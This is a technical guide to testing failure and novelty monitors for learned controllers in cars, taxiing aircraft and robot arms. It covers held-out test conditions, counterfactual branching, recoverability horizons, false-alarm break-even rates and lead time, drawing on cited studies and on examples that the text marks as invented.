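The tester should hold out a whole condition from the training data, such as an hour of the day, a season, an airport or a type of road user. The usual method, setting aside pictures at random, tests almost nothing unfamiliar. If an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and records one picture a second, nearly every picture set aside was taken 5 m from a training picture, in the same light. Most of the held-out conditions should lie inside the ODD, where operators expect the vehicle to keep going.

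Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, trained a failure detector on simulated pictures of three airports at 9:00 and 21:00, under clear and overcast skies. They tested it at the same airports at 17:00, and at two airports that were not in the training set, San Francisco and Newark.

In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos tested a novelty detector on a Boeing collection of airport pictures. Koutsoukos trained the detector on 23,403 pictures of aircraft and ground vehicles, leaving out people, then tested it on 3,249 pictures of the known types and 1,135 of people. Its AUROC for telling people from the known types was about 0.85. No vehicle moved in this test, so it did not measure whether a warning would have come early enough.

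Familiar factors can also appear in a new combination. Gupta and colleagues trained on all 12 combinations of two times of day, two kinds of sky and three airports. A tester could train on 11 and hold out, for example, an overcast night in Atlanta. The network would then have trained on pictures of overcast skies, of night and of Atlanta, but never all three together. Such combinations are easy to overlook because each factor still appears in a list of the training conditions.

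Some held-out conditions should also remain hidden from the people who design the monitor. If they know that the test will include snow, they can choose a detector that works well in snow, or adjust its threshold until the snow runs pass. An independent team should therefore choose a few conditions, keep them secret and run them only after the designers have fixed every threshold. Each condition can be used this way only once, because the designers may draw on its result when they revise the monitor.

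After the test, a developer will usually want to train on the held-out snow pictures as well, so the network that goes into the vehicle is not the one that was tested. Repeating the experiment with a different condition left out each time partly solves this problem. If five networks, each trained without one of five airports, all work at the airport left out of their training, a network trained on all five will probably work at a sixth, though it still needs to be tested there.

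### Raising the shift in steps

Gradually making the test conditions less like the training data, instead of testing a single unfamiliar condition, shows where the controller begins to fail and whether the alarms begin at about the same point. Koutsoukos's other example suits this well because it uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with a rain setting from 0 to 100. A car approaches a stopped car from about 100 m away at 90 to 100 km/h, and a network estimates the distance from camera pictures. The network and its novelty detectors learned only from rain settings between 0 and 20.

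The table shows what a stepped test of two detectors might find (the figures are invented).

| Rain setting | Runs in which the controller alone fails | Runs in which detector A alarms | Runs in which detector B alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 40 | 1% | 60% | 2% |
| 60 | 5% | 95% | 8% |
| 80 | 40% | 100% | 35% |
| 100 | 90% | 100% | 60% |

Detector A is better at detecting novelty, since the rain is outside the training range from 40 upwards, but at 40 almost all its alarms are false. Detector B's alarms match the controller's failures much more closely, but at 100 it gives no alarm in at least 30 per cent of the runs, all of which would end in a crash. Detector A would have looked almost perfect if tested only at 20 and 100.

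Rain in Koutsoukos's simulation changes only the image, so its effect on the network is easy to isolate. Real rain also makes the road slippery. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops from 100 km/h in about 48 m, but if rain halves the deceleration, it needs 96 m, nearly the whole starting distance. A test suite should include rain both with and without the loss of grip, because a network with a small error in its distance estimate might stop in time on a road with normal grip but crash on a slippery one.

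In a study published in October 2024, He and Schumann measured conditions by the hour of the day. Their tool, SYSAI, uses the results of simulated taxi runs to build a statistical model of which conditions are safe. The model then helps choose the next run, with extra attention to the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. The network had trouble both before and after the hours when it performed well. Pictures taken before 9:00 were darker, which made performance worse.

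He and Schumann turned the results into rules for a monitor that reads the aircraft's signals once a second. Besides the limit on operating hours, the rules cover fog, image brightness and whether the aircraft is on a part of the runway that the training data cover. The monitor tolerates short violations because it would otherwise raise too many false alarms.

The rule on hours is more useful than a novelty detector here because it permits taxiing at noon. But it uses the time of day only as an approximate guide to the shadow. On an overcast afternoon there may be no shadow at 15:00, so the monitor might keep the aircraft parked even though the network could steer well. In winter, or on a runway that points another way, the shadow may reach the part of the image where it causes trouble earlier in the day. Testers should therefore repeat the steps in another season and under cloud before relying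 on the rule.

### Showing that a condition was absent

Showing that a condition is out-of-distribution requires a record of the training data. For each recording, the developer should list the place, date, hour, weather and sensors, and should keep a record of the search that found no match for the held-out condition. Labels alone are not enough, because a recording marked "clear" may contain ten minutes of rain. The developer can also compare each test picture with the most similar training pictures and have a person check the closest pairs.

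A test can fall outside the training data because of the aircraft's position as well as the weather. He and Schumann plotted the camera positions in one training set and found that they followed typical taxi runs from the start of the runway. An aircraft that joined the runway halfway along would therefore be in a position unlike those in the training set, whatever the light.

The record should include any data used to train earlier versions of the network, as well as synthetic images, because many developers add artificial rain or darkness to their training data. It should have separate entries for the controller, the monitor and the data used to set the alarm threshold. Gupta and colleagues excluded data from 17:00 when training their detector, but they used an already trained steering network. Their results therefore show how the detector performs at an hour it was not trained on, but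 not whether that hour was also new to the controller.

Unless the training data is disclosed, a tester cannot establish that a condition was absent from it. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) faced this problem with *Fail2Drive*, a benchmark for driving networks, some of which started from models trained on huge internet collections. They considered it impractical to trace what those collections contain, so they created situations that are unlikely to appear in recorded driving and forbade developers to train on them.

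The tester can also use an object built after the network's training ended, or ask the developer for a signed statement on whether the training data included a named condition. If neither is possible, the tester should mark the condition as unconfirmed. A failure in an unconfirmed condition is just as serious, but a success might only mean that the network had trained on something similar.

### Reconstruction error

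In the comparison by Grewal and colleagues, SelfOracle predicted failures in extreme weather much better than failures of defective networks. It measures how well a second network, an autoencoder, can rebuild the camera picture after compressing it into a short code. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) trained the autoencoder only on pictures from normal driving, so it usually rebuilds unfamiliar pictures badly. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and those of the copy.

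To set the alarm threshold, Stocco and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, which suits positive quantities with a long upper tail, to the errors from normal driving. They then choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as one in 1,000, and use the error that normal driving exceeds at that rate as the threshold. In the simplest gamma distribution, the threshold is 6.9 times the average error for a rate of one in 1,000 and 9.2 times for one in 10,000.

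The calculation uses only data from normal driving. This is a major practical advantage because a developer needs no examples of failure, but it also means the threshold does not indicate how much rain the controller can handle.

Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in a simulator that could add night, rain and snow, all absent from the driving networks' training data. In one example drive, the error was low in sunshine. It rose moderately in light rain, when the car no longer followed the centre of the road, and crossed the threshold in heavy rain at night, when the car drove off the road. Over 72 simulations, SelfOracle predicted 77 per cent of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead.

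SelfOracle's false-alarm rate of 1 per cent applies only to normal driving. It does not measure how often SelfOracle would have stopped a car that was coping well with light rain, which is what a tester most needs to know about a novelty detector.

### A running test with an alarm threshold

A single odd picture may only show a splash on the lens, so Koutsoukos combines evidence over time. The detector first scores how strange each picture is, and this score can again be a reconstruction error. It then compares the score with those of a separate set of familiar pictures, called the calibration set. The p-value is the share of calibration pictures that are at least as strange. A p-value of 0.5 is ordinary, while 0.01 means that only one calibration picture in 100 is at least as strange.

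In one version, the autoencoder makes several slightly different copies of each picture, which gives several p-values p₁, p₂, … pₙ. The detector combines them into a single number called a martingale:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ ε pₖ^(ε−1) dε

The name comes from the mathematics of fair betting. M behaves like the winnings of a gambler who bets that the p-values will be small and who, on average, makes no profit if the picture is familiar. M is about 0.2 for ten p-values of 0.5 and about 2,100 for ten p-values of 0.05.

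The detector then keeps a running total and raises the alarm when the total passes a threshold. After each picture, it adds M to the total and subtracts a fixed allowance δ, but never lets the total fall below zero. Suppose δ is 2, the threshold is 20, and a stretch of slightly strange pictures gives M = 5 each time. The total grows by 3 per picture and passes the threshold at the seventh. A single such picture between ordinary ones raises the total from zero to 3, and the next two pictures bring it back to zero.

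At 20 pictures a second, seven pictures take about a third of a second, and a car at 100 km/h travels almost 10 m in that time. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but leave less distance for braking, so the tester should choose the threshold in closed-loop runs that include the fallback.

Koutsoukos also tries to ignore novelty that does not matter to the controller. The detector multiplies the reconstruction error by a saliency map, which shows which parts of the picture most affect the controller's output. An unusual cloud would then count for little if the network steers by the road markings. But the map comes from the network under test, so if the network wrongly ignores a person in unusual clothing, the weighting may hide that person from the detector too. A test suite can check for this by placing the same new object where it is harmless and then where it blocks the road.

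### Detectors trained on failures of the whole vehicle

Gupta and colleagues used a mathematical method called reachability analysis to find where the TaxiNet system fails. For a fine grid of positions and headings, they traced the aircraft's path and marked every starting state from which it would leave the runway within eight seconds. They repeated this for the 12 combinations of hour, sky conditions and airport, sampled 20,000 states from each, and rendered the image the camera would take in each state. This let them label all 240,000 images "safe" or "failure" without inspecting them, and they trained a classifier on the labeled images.

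The table shows the results in the held-out conditions, with figures for clear and overcast skies.

| Airport | In the detector's training data | Failure pictures detected | Pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moses Lake | Yes, at other hours | 91.5% / 92.2% | 95.9% / 97.0% |
| Atlanta | Yes, at other hours | 97.4% / 95.9% | 98.2% / 98.0% |
| Eielson | Yes, at other hours | 93.2% / 93.7% | 97.7% / 98.0% |
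| Newark | No | 96.3% / 94.2% | 96.3% / 96.7% |
| San Francisco | No | 90.3% / 90.6% | 89.7% / 90.6% |

The detector missed at most one in ten failure pictures, even at an airport it had not trained on. False alarms are harder to judge because the table does not list them separately. If a quarter of the pictures were failures, roughly the share in one condition at Moses Lake, then under clear skies the detector would have raised false alarms on about 3 per cent of safe pictures at Moses Lake and 10 per cent at San Francisco. On that assumption, the new runway would have increased false alarms far more than missed failures.

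The same study shows that the network's error is a poor proxy for vehicle failure. In some states, the aircraft stayed on the runway even though the network badly misjudged its position, while in others a small error grew until the aircraft left the runway. Disagreement among an ensemble of five taxiing networks was also an unreliable warning, because the networks agreed on a wrong answer in some states that led to failure and disagreed in some that were safe. Grewal and colleagues had better results, but they counted warnings before a crash, while Gupta and colleagues compared the disagreement with the outcome from each starting state.

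Training on failures also made the detector sensitive to context. It flagged pictures taken close to the runway edge by day, but not a similar picture at night, when the runway lights helped the taxiing network estimate the aircraft's position. However, it did poorly on a runway with yellow lines, which caused errors in the taxiing network but did not appear in the detector's training data. A detector trained on failures can miss a failure with a new cause, and a novelty detector is most likely to help in that situation.

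The fallback reduced the speed by 0.01 m/s for each flagged picture, and the learned controller resumed as soon as a picture looked safe. In one condition at Moses Lake, this cut the share of starting states that led to failure from 25.75 to 18.24 per cent, so about seven in ten of the failing states still failed. Some of them were probably too close to the edge for any fallback to prevent failure, but the braking was also very gentle. At the 25 pictures a second that the system could process, an aircraft at 5 m/s would take 20 seconds and 50 m to stop. With a heading error of 10 degrees, it would drift almost 9 m sideways in that distance. A test with firmer braking would show how much of the remaining failure was due to the fallback.

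### Familiar and unfamiliar routes in pairs

Fail2Drive applies the same comparison to whole drives. It has 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, averaging 219 m. The two routes in a pair share the same road, starting points, traffic and goal, but one adds a single unfamiliar element. A difference in performance within a pair is therefore much easier to attribute to one cause than a difference between two towns.

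The 17 new kinds of scenario fall into four groups. In the first, the car must steer around an object of unfamiliar shape. In the second, it must brake for something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The third requires unusual behaviour, such as waiting in front of a completely blocked road. The fourth adds things that should not affect the car's driving, such as a traffic cone in the next lane or pedestrians standing safely on the pavement. The fourth group can therefore be used to test for unnecessary interventions, although the benchmark includes no separate monitor.

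Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned controllers with three random seeds each. The table gives the share of routes completed successfully.

| Controller | Main input | Familiar routes | Unfamiliar routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
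| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Handwritten planner | Exact positions from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The handwritten planner was not one of the seven. Its result shows that a car can complete nearly all the routes, but it is not evidence of adaptability, because the team had extended the planner to handle the new scenarios.

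The average success rate of the seven controllers fell by 22.8 per cent, or about 15 percentage points. *BLUE* (2026), a study of driving models that use language, gives the formula for the relative change as 100 × (unfamiliar − familiar)/familiar. A given loss in points is a larger relative fall for a weak controller because its familiar success rate is lower. UniAD's relative fall of 24 per cent is slightly larger than TransFuser++'s 22 per cent, but UniAD lost 9 points and TransFuser++ lost 17. A suite should report the success rates in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, as the benchmark does, and not only the change. Orion's loss of 6 points, or about six routes in 100, is weak evidence of a difference on its own.

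Even the best learned controller failed on 15 per cent of the familiar routes. A monitor that reacted only to novelty would not have intervened on those routes.

Scenarios that required unusual behaviour caused the largest losses. The four strongest controllers lost an average of 53.6 per cent in these scenarios on a combined score of driving quality and success. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5 per cent when trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road. It received the exact position of every object, so its difficulty cannot have been in interpreting images, and a detector of unfamiliar images would not have addressed it.

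In the most extreme scenario, a large wall blocked the road, and in four of its five versions the wall carried a full-size picture of a road. The four controllers' scores fell from almost perfect to zero. TransFuser++ failed too, even though it has lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to a wall regardless of the picture on it. This suggests using the scenario to test a simple monitor that checks the lidar for anything solid in the car's path, whether or not the object is unfamiliar.

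Fail2Drive is public, so a developer who obeys the ban on training on its scenarios can still study them and design a controller to handle them. Gerstenecker and colleagues also released the tools they used to build the routes. A test team can use these tools to make a private set of routes and keep it secret until the controller and monitor are final.

### Reflective clothing at night

The German motoring club ADAC showed that standard tests can miss an ordinary condition. n-tv's *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten* (2026) reported on 27 October that automatic emergency braking in six current cars had trouble with reflective clothing in the dark. According to mobiFlip's *ADAC-Studie* (2026), the cars were the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra.

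| Pedestrian in the dark | Result |
|---|---|
| Adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest | All six cars avoided a collision |
| Person in standard reflective workwear | Almost all reacted too late or not at all |
| Child dummy in dark clothing | All six cars detected it |
| Child dummy in reflective clothing with a school satchel | Almost all failed |

The Mercedes was the only car to detect a child in reflective clothing who ran out from behind a parked car. ADAC modelled its tests on the night tests of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, but Euro NCAP's scenarios do not include reflective clothing. A car could therefore do well in the official night tests and still miss a road worker wearing it.

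ADAC set a separate reference speed for each car, so the results cannot be used to rank the six. Conditions can still be compared within each car, with the child in dark clothing as the familiar condition. The results are also consistent with cars having trouble when familiar factors appear in a new combination. The cars handled darkness, a child and a reflective vest, but most failed when the reflective material was on a child or arranged differently on the body.

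ADAC suspects that the fault lies more in the software that classifies road users than in the sensors. Auto24's *ADAC виявила, що сучасні авто "зависають" від світловідбивного одягу* adds that reflectors placed low on the body caused the trouble, and that an update could improve cars already on the road. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows whether reflective clothing was missing from the training data. The test shows only that the prescribed scenarios did not include it, and the networks may have failed on the kind of images they were trained on.

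The problem extends beyond these six cars. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* describes American tests in which four vehicles approached a robotic pedestrian at 25 mph, by day and by night. Results were mixed when the pedestrian wore high-visibility clothing.

To find the cause, a tester could move the reflective strips from the chest to the hip, knee and ankle in turn, using the same dummy at the same speed. After a software update, the repeat test should use new strip arrangements as well as ADAC's, since a manufacturer could train on those. It should also include reflective posts and signs beside the road, because a car that learned to brake for every bright strip would pass all the pedestrian runs but brake needlessly at roadworks.

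## Judging whether an intervention was right

If a monitor halts a taxiing aircraft 5 m from the centreline, the aircraft stays on the runway, but it might have stayed there without the halt. The run cannot show whether the halt was needed, because the halt prevented whatever the controller would have done next.

Safety drivers create the same problem on public roads. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo dealt with it over 6.1 million miles that its cars drove in 2019 with a trained operator on board. When an operator took over, Waymo simulated the next few seconds as if the operator had not, using the software version that was in the car at the time, and checked whether the simulated car would have touched anyone.

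A simulation that replays other road users exactly as recorded can produce false collisions. Suppose the car begins to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and speeds up again, so the driver behind never brakes. If the simulated car keeps slowing, the recorded driver runs into the back of it, although a real driver would probably have braked. In such cases, Waymo replaced the recording with a model of how people brake and swerve.

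More than 99.9 per cent of takeovers led to no contact in simulation, and the simulations produced 29 contacts in total. Very few takeovers had anything to do with safety, so the high percentage does not mean that the operators were overcautious. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations "informative, but not definitive". Their model gives each road user a single reaction, while real reaction times vary enough to affect whether two cars touch.

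### Running the rest of the test both ways

In a test that takes place entirely in simulation, the tester can go back to the moment of the alarm and try both options. This method, counterfactual branching, has four steps:

1. Run the scenario and save the full state of the simulation at regular intervals and at every alarm.
2. Restore a saved state and let the learned controller continue alone. Repeat this several times with different sensor noise, gusts and reactions from other road users.
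3. Restore the same state and repeat the runs with the fallback in control.
4. Compare how the two sets of runs, or branches, ended.

The table shows what four alarms might look like after 20 branches of each kind (the figures are invented).

| Alarm | Crashes without the intervention | Crashes with it | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 | Necessary and in time |
| B | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Unnecessary |
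| C | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | Too late |
| D | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 | Probably harmful |

Many alarms will fall between these cases. If the controller crashes in 6 of 20 branches and the fallback in none, the controller would usually have avoided a crash, but few people would accept a 30 per cent chance of a crash to avoid a short stop. The tester therefore has to decide in advance how likely a crash must be for an intervention to count as necessary. Twenty branches are also too few to rule out a moderate risk, because a controller with a 10 per cent chance of crashing in each will complete all 20 without a crash about one time in eight.

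Branches can also show that no response would have helped. *XMind* (2026) cites work by Nishiyama and colleagues that uses counterfactual simulation to separate a driving planner's avoidable failures from its unavoidable ones.

Other road users must be able to react in the branches. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) uses the CARLA simulator to rerun a scene with a different action by the car, while everything else moves exactly as before. This is a sensible way to score models that predict the effect of an action, but in a test of emergency braking, the car behind would run into the braking car, as in the Waymo example.

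### Checking that a restored run repeats the original

The full state includes positions and speeds, the controller's memory of recent images, the monitor's running totals, commands that have not yet reached the brakes, and the simulator's place in each sequence of random numbers.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) shows how easily a saved state can omit something needed to repeat a run. The study concerns software agents, not vehicles. Each of 24 saved states was restored five times, and a checksum confirmed that the five copies were identical. When the simulated tools failed at random 5 per cent of the time, the five runs disagreed for 17 of the 24 states. At a 20 per cent failure rate, they disagreed for 22. The saved states had left out the current position in the random sequence. Once the software saved that too, the runs repeated exactly.

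*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists further sources of variation in driving simulators: physics calculations, image rendering, programs that run in parallel, and changes in the neural network's response time.

Before interpreting any branches, the tester should restore some states, change nothing, and check that each run follows the original to its end. If the simulator cannot repeat a run exactly, the tester can measure how often unchanged runs end the same way. If 10 per cent of them end in a crash that the original run avoided, a 10-point difference in crash rate between branches with and without the intervention may not be caused by it.

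### The recoverability horizon

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, October 2026) applied branching on a large scale to simulated robot arms rather than vehicles. Two neural networks, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, controlled the arms, using camera images and a written instruction to move objects on a table. All 262 failures in the 1,562 runs occurred because the arm had not finished after 220 steps.

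The team saved the state every 8 or 10 steps and ran 128,340 branches. All 3,000 replays in their main check matched the original movements exactly. In a stricter check, the team found that some restored runs with simulated sensor noise received different observations from the originals, so they fixed the error and repeated the affected branches.

They compared two responses. In one, the network simply continued. In the other, the arm followed a fixed recovery script, in which it paused, sometimes lowered and released the object, and pulled back before the network resumed. A state counted as recoverable if at least one available response had a good enough chance of success in the time left. The recoverability horizon is the latest saved state that passes this test:

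H = the largest t for which maxₐ Q(t, a) ≥ m

Here Q(t, a) is the chance of success if response a starts at step t, and m is the minimum acceptable chance, which the team set at 50 per cent for the main results. They used a cautious estimate of Q, so at least three of four branches had to succeed. Near the boundary they ran 16 branches and required at least ten successes.

| Controller | Failed runs | Recoverable if the network continues | Recoverable with the script |
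|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5 | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened further | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, 34 of the 66 failures were recoverable when both responses were available, compared with 14 when the network could only continue. In the other 32, neither response had a good chance from any saved state. The script also gave the monitor more time, typically moving the horizon 40 steps later in the 13 failures that were recoverable both ways.

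The script did not always help. It made fewer failures recoverable with the weakened controllers, perhaps because it used up 20 or 30 of the remaining steps. An alarm that triggers the script could therefore be right for one controller and wrong for another in the same situation.

A vehicle's horizon depends on its fallback in the same way. In the earlier taxiing example, an aircraft at 10 m/s with a heading error of 5 degrees had to halt before it was 5.4 m from the centreline. The horizon would be later if the fallback could also steer back towards the line, and earlier if the aircraft rolled onto a wet patch where it could brake only half as hard.

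A state can also become recoverable again. In 8 of 20 failures that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues examined more closely, the script's chance of success did not simply decline over time. A car could show the same pattern while overtaking, since stopping may be safe before and after the manoeuvre but not during it. Testers therefore need to branch from every saved state to find the horizon, rather than use binary search.

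### Detection scores and the value of acting

The same study compared several monitors. One counted the steps since the arm had last made progress, another measured how jerky its commands were, and others used the activity inside the network or the disagreement between repeated outputs. The team scored 15 combinations of monitor and test set on five common measures of detection and timing, and 61 of the 75 results favoured the monitor.

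The team then calculated whether stopping and restarting the task at each alarm would lower the average cost of completing it. None of the 15 combinations showed a clear advantage for the monitor over never intervening. The results are not independent because the test sets overlap, but the contrast with the detection scores is still large.

Run length explains part of the contrast. Every failed run lasted the full 220 steps, so elapsed time alone separated failures from successes perfectly. The progress monitor had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole runs but 0.637 when it could use only the early part. Driving tests can have the opposite problem, because a crash usually ends a run early. A detection score should therefore compare failed and successful runs at the same point in time.

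To find out how many false alarms a monitor can afford, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compare what it saves with what it wastes. A failed attempt ends in a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the remaining time. Stopping a successful attempt wastes a reset and requires a new attempt, which may itself fail. The savings and losses are equal at the false-alarm rate

f* = p/(1 − p) × d·c·(T − t₁)/(Δ + C)

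where Δ = 1 + c·(t₂ − S). All costs are in resets, so a reset costs 1. The values in the table are for the progress monitor with OpenVLA-OFT.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of runs that fail | 0.1372 |
| d | Share of failed runs in which the monitor alarms | 0.879 |
| c | Cost of one step | 0.1/97 = 0.00103 |
| T | Length of a failed run | 220 steps |
| t₁ | Average time of a correct alarm | Step 133.0 |
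| t₂ | Average time of a false alarm | Step 61.9 |
| S | Average length the falsely stopped runs would have had | 116 steps |
| C | Average cost of completing the task without a monitor | 0.2972 |

Stopping a failed run saves 87 steps on average, worth 0.090 resets. The monitor alarms in 87.9 per cent of failed runs, so it saves about 0.079 resets per failed run. A false alarm wastes a reset but saves the 54 steps that the run still needed, so Δ is 0.944. Adding the cost of completing the task again brings the total to 1.241. The ratio of failed to successful runs is 0.1372/0.8628 = 0.159, so

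f* = 0.159 × 0.079/1.241 = 0.0101

The monitor breaks even if it stops 1.01 per cent of the successful runs. The team tuned it for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, but in the final test it reached 7.25 per cent and required 0.08 more resets per completed task than having no monitor. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only about 3 per cent.

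The penalties are assumptions. The team set the penalty for a typical successful run at a tenth of that for a reset, but the progress monitor still did worse when they tried fractions from a twentieth to a half. How often the controller fails matters more. With a weakened controller that failed in 34 per cent of runs, one of the monitors that used the network's internal activity did reduce the overall penalty.

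### When the failure is a crash

The formula needs three changes for a vehicle. A correct intervention now prevents a crash, not just some wasted time. It does so only if the fallback works from the state in which it takes over. And a needless intervention can itself cause a crash. A simple version is

f* = p/(1 − p) × d·r·L/(F + k·L)

where L is the cost of a crash and F the cost of a needless intervention that does no harm. The factor r is how much the intervention reduces the chance of a crash in a run that would otherwise have crashed, and k is the chance that a needless intervention causes one. Branching can measure r, and also k if it is not too small.

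Suppose one run in 10,000 would end in a crash, the monitor alarms in 95 per cent of those runs, and a crash is as bad as 10,000 needless stops. (All figures are invented.)

| Reduction in the chance of a crash (r) | Chance that a needless stop causes a crash (k) | Break-even share of safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 76% |
| 80% | 1 in 10,000 | 38% |
| 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 7% |
| 10% (alarms mostly too late) | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |

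Even when crashes are very harmful, not every false alarm is justified. If needless stops are dangerous or the alarms come late, the limit on false alarms can be as strict as it was for the robot arms. The first row is also unrealistic because nobody would keep using a vehicle that stopped needlessly in three out of four runs, so a developer also needs an upper limit based on what users will tolerate.

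### Lead time

Lead time is the time between an alarm and the harm it warns of. Some tests count an alarm as correct if it comes within a fixed window, such as the last three seconds before a collision. But the time a vehicle needs depends on its speed, its brakes and the delay before they act. To stop in front of a fixed object, a vehicle at speed v with braking deceleration a and delay τ must receive the alarm at least

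τ + v/(2a)

seconds before it would hit the object at its current speed. The same formula applies to an aircraft rolling at a steady angle towards the runway edge. The table assumes a delay of half a second.

| Situation | Latest useful alarm |
|---|---|
| Car at 30 km/h on a dry road (8 m/s²) | 1.0 s before impact |
| Car at 100 km/h on a dry road (8 m/s²) | 2.2 s before impact |
| Car at 100 km/h on a wet road (4 m/s²) | 4.0 s before impact |
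| Aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s (2 m/s²) | 1.75 s before the edge |
| Aircraft taxiing at 10 m/s (2 m/s²) | 3.0 s before the edge |

An alarm three seconds ahead leaves two seconds to spare in the slow car and none in the faster aircraft, but comes a second too late on the wet road. The window can also penalise a monitor unfairly. If another car cuts in 1.5 seconds before a collision, no monitor can warn three seconds ahead, but prompt braking may still prevent the crash.

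A better measure is the time between the alarm and the recoverability horizon. An alarm even half a second after the horizon is not useful, however long the vehicle then takes to crash. When the network continued, every real monitor in the robot study alarmed after the horizon in more than half of the failures it could be scored on. Timing results also need a comparison with chance. With OpenVLA-OFT, the horizon often came so early that an alarm at a random time would have been late in about 73 per cent of recoverable failures.

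### Frames, runs and hours

At ten frames a second, a monitor checks 36,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent means false alarms in 1,800 frames an hour. If those frames come in two-second bursts, the monitor raises 90 separate alarms an hour, or one every 40 seconds, and it raises far more if they are scattered.

Even a very low false-alarm rate per frame can affect many runs. With one-minute runs of 600 frames and a rate of 0.01 per cent per frame, about 6 per cent of safe runs would contain at least one false alarm if frames were independent. Neighbouring frames are usually similar, so in practice false alarms tend to cluster and affect fewer runs. The tester should therefore count the runs with false alarms directly instead of calculating their number from the rate per frame.

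A larger share of a monitor's alarms are false when failures are rarer, as the earlier comparison of a good and a poor controller showed. Suppose one run in 10,000 would fail, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of failures but raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe runs. In a million runs, 100 would fail, and the monitor would catch 95 of them. It would also raise an alarm in 9,999 of the 999,900 safe runs. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, about one in 106, would be correct.

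For half its alarms to be correct, the monitor could alarm in only about one in 10,500 safe runs. Whether one in 106 is acceptable depends on the response to an alarm. It may be worth slowing down briefly a hundred times to prevent one crash, but probably not making a hundred emergency stops on a motorway.

### Predicting takeovers on real roads

In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report results per hour of driving, which makes it much easier to imagine what the alarms would be like for a driver. They collected 204.9 hours of everyday driving by 173 people whose cars could steer or keep their distance automatically, and trained models to predict whether a driver would take back control within the next three seconds. The main results come from drivers who were not in the training data.

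The models could use the driver's own steering and pedal inputs in the detection test but not in the anticipation test, where their data ended at least a second before the driver began to act. The table shows the share of takeovers that two of the models caught at different numbers of false alarms per hour.

| Test and model | 0.5 per hour | 1 per hour | 2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, vehicle signals | 27% | 28% | 30% |
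| Detection, vehicle signals and driver's posture | 27% | 28% | 32% |
| Anticipation, vehicle signals | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anticipation, vehicle signals and driver's posture | 1% | 2% | 2% |

The models recognised some takeovers that were already under way but predicted almost none in advance. Longer recordings and more complex networks did not help much, so the data may lack the necessary information. The anticipation test contained only 92 takeovers, so 2 per cent of them is two events.

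For the takeovers that the detection models caught at one false alarm per hour, the median lead time was three seconds. This was the longest lead time the test could record, and the median excludes the more than 70 per cent of takeovers that the models missed, so it does not show that drivers would usually get three seconds' notice.

Wang and colleagues divide safe driving into three-second stretches and count each stretch with an alarm as one false alarm. An hour has 1,200 such stretches, so one false alarm per hour means a rate below 0.1 per cent. A rate of 5 per cent would mean 60 false alarms per hour.

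The results are better evidence of how well a monitor predicts driver takeovers than of how well it prevents crashes. Drivers take back control for many harmless reasons, such as leaving a motorway, and the recordings do not show what would have happened if they had not. A monitor could miss most takeovers and still catch the dangerous ones, or catch most takeovers and miss the dangerous ones.

### Limiting false alarms over a whole run

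A monitor that checks the vehicle repeatedly can raise a false alarm at every check. If the chance is 5 per cent at each of 400 independent checks, at least one false alarm is practically certain. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole run, rather than the chance at each check.

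The method relies on a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state of the vehicle. B is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average from one step to the next. A vehicle that starts at B = 0.02 then has at most a 2 per cent chance of ever becoming unsafe. But when a neural network has learned B from data, the certificate may be wrong or may become invalid when conditions change.

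The monitor tests whether B is rising more than it should. Its score M starts at 1, and after each step the monitor multiplies it by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in B and λ is a weight based on earlier steps. If the certificate is valid, M is not expected to rise at any step, as in Koutsoukos's novelty detector, so the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20. This limit holds however often the monitor checks.

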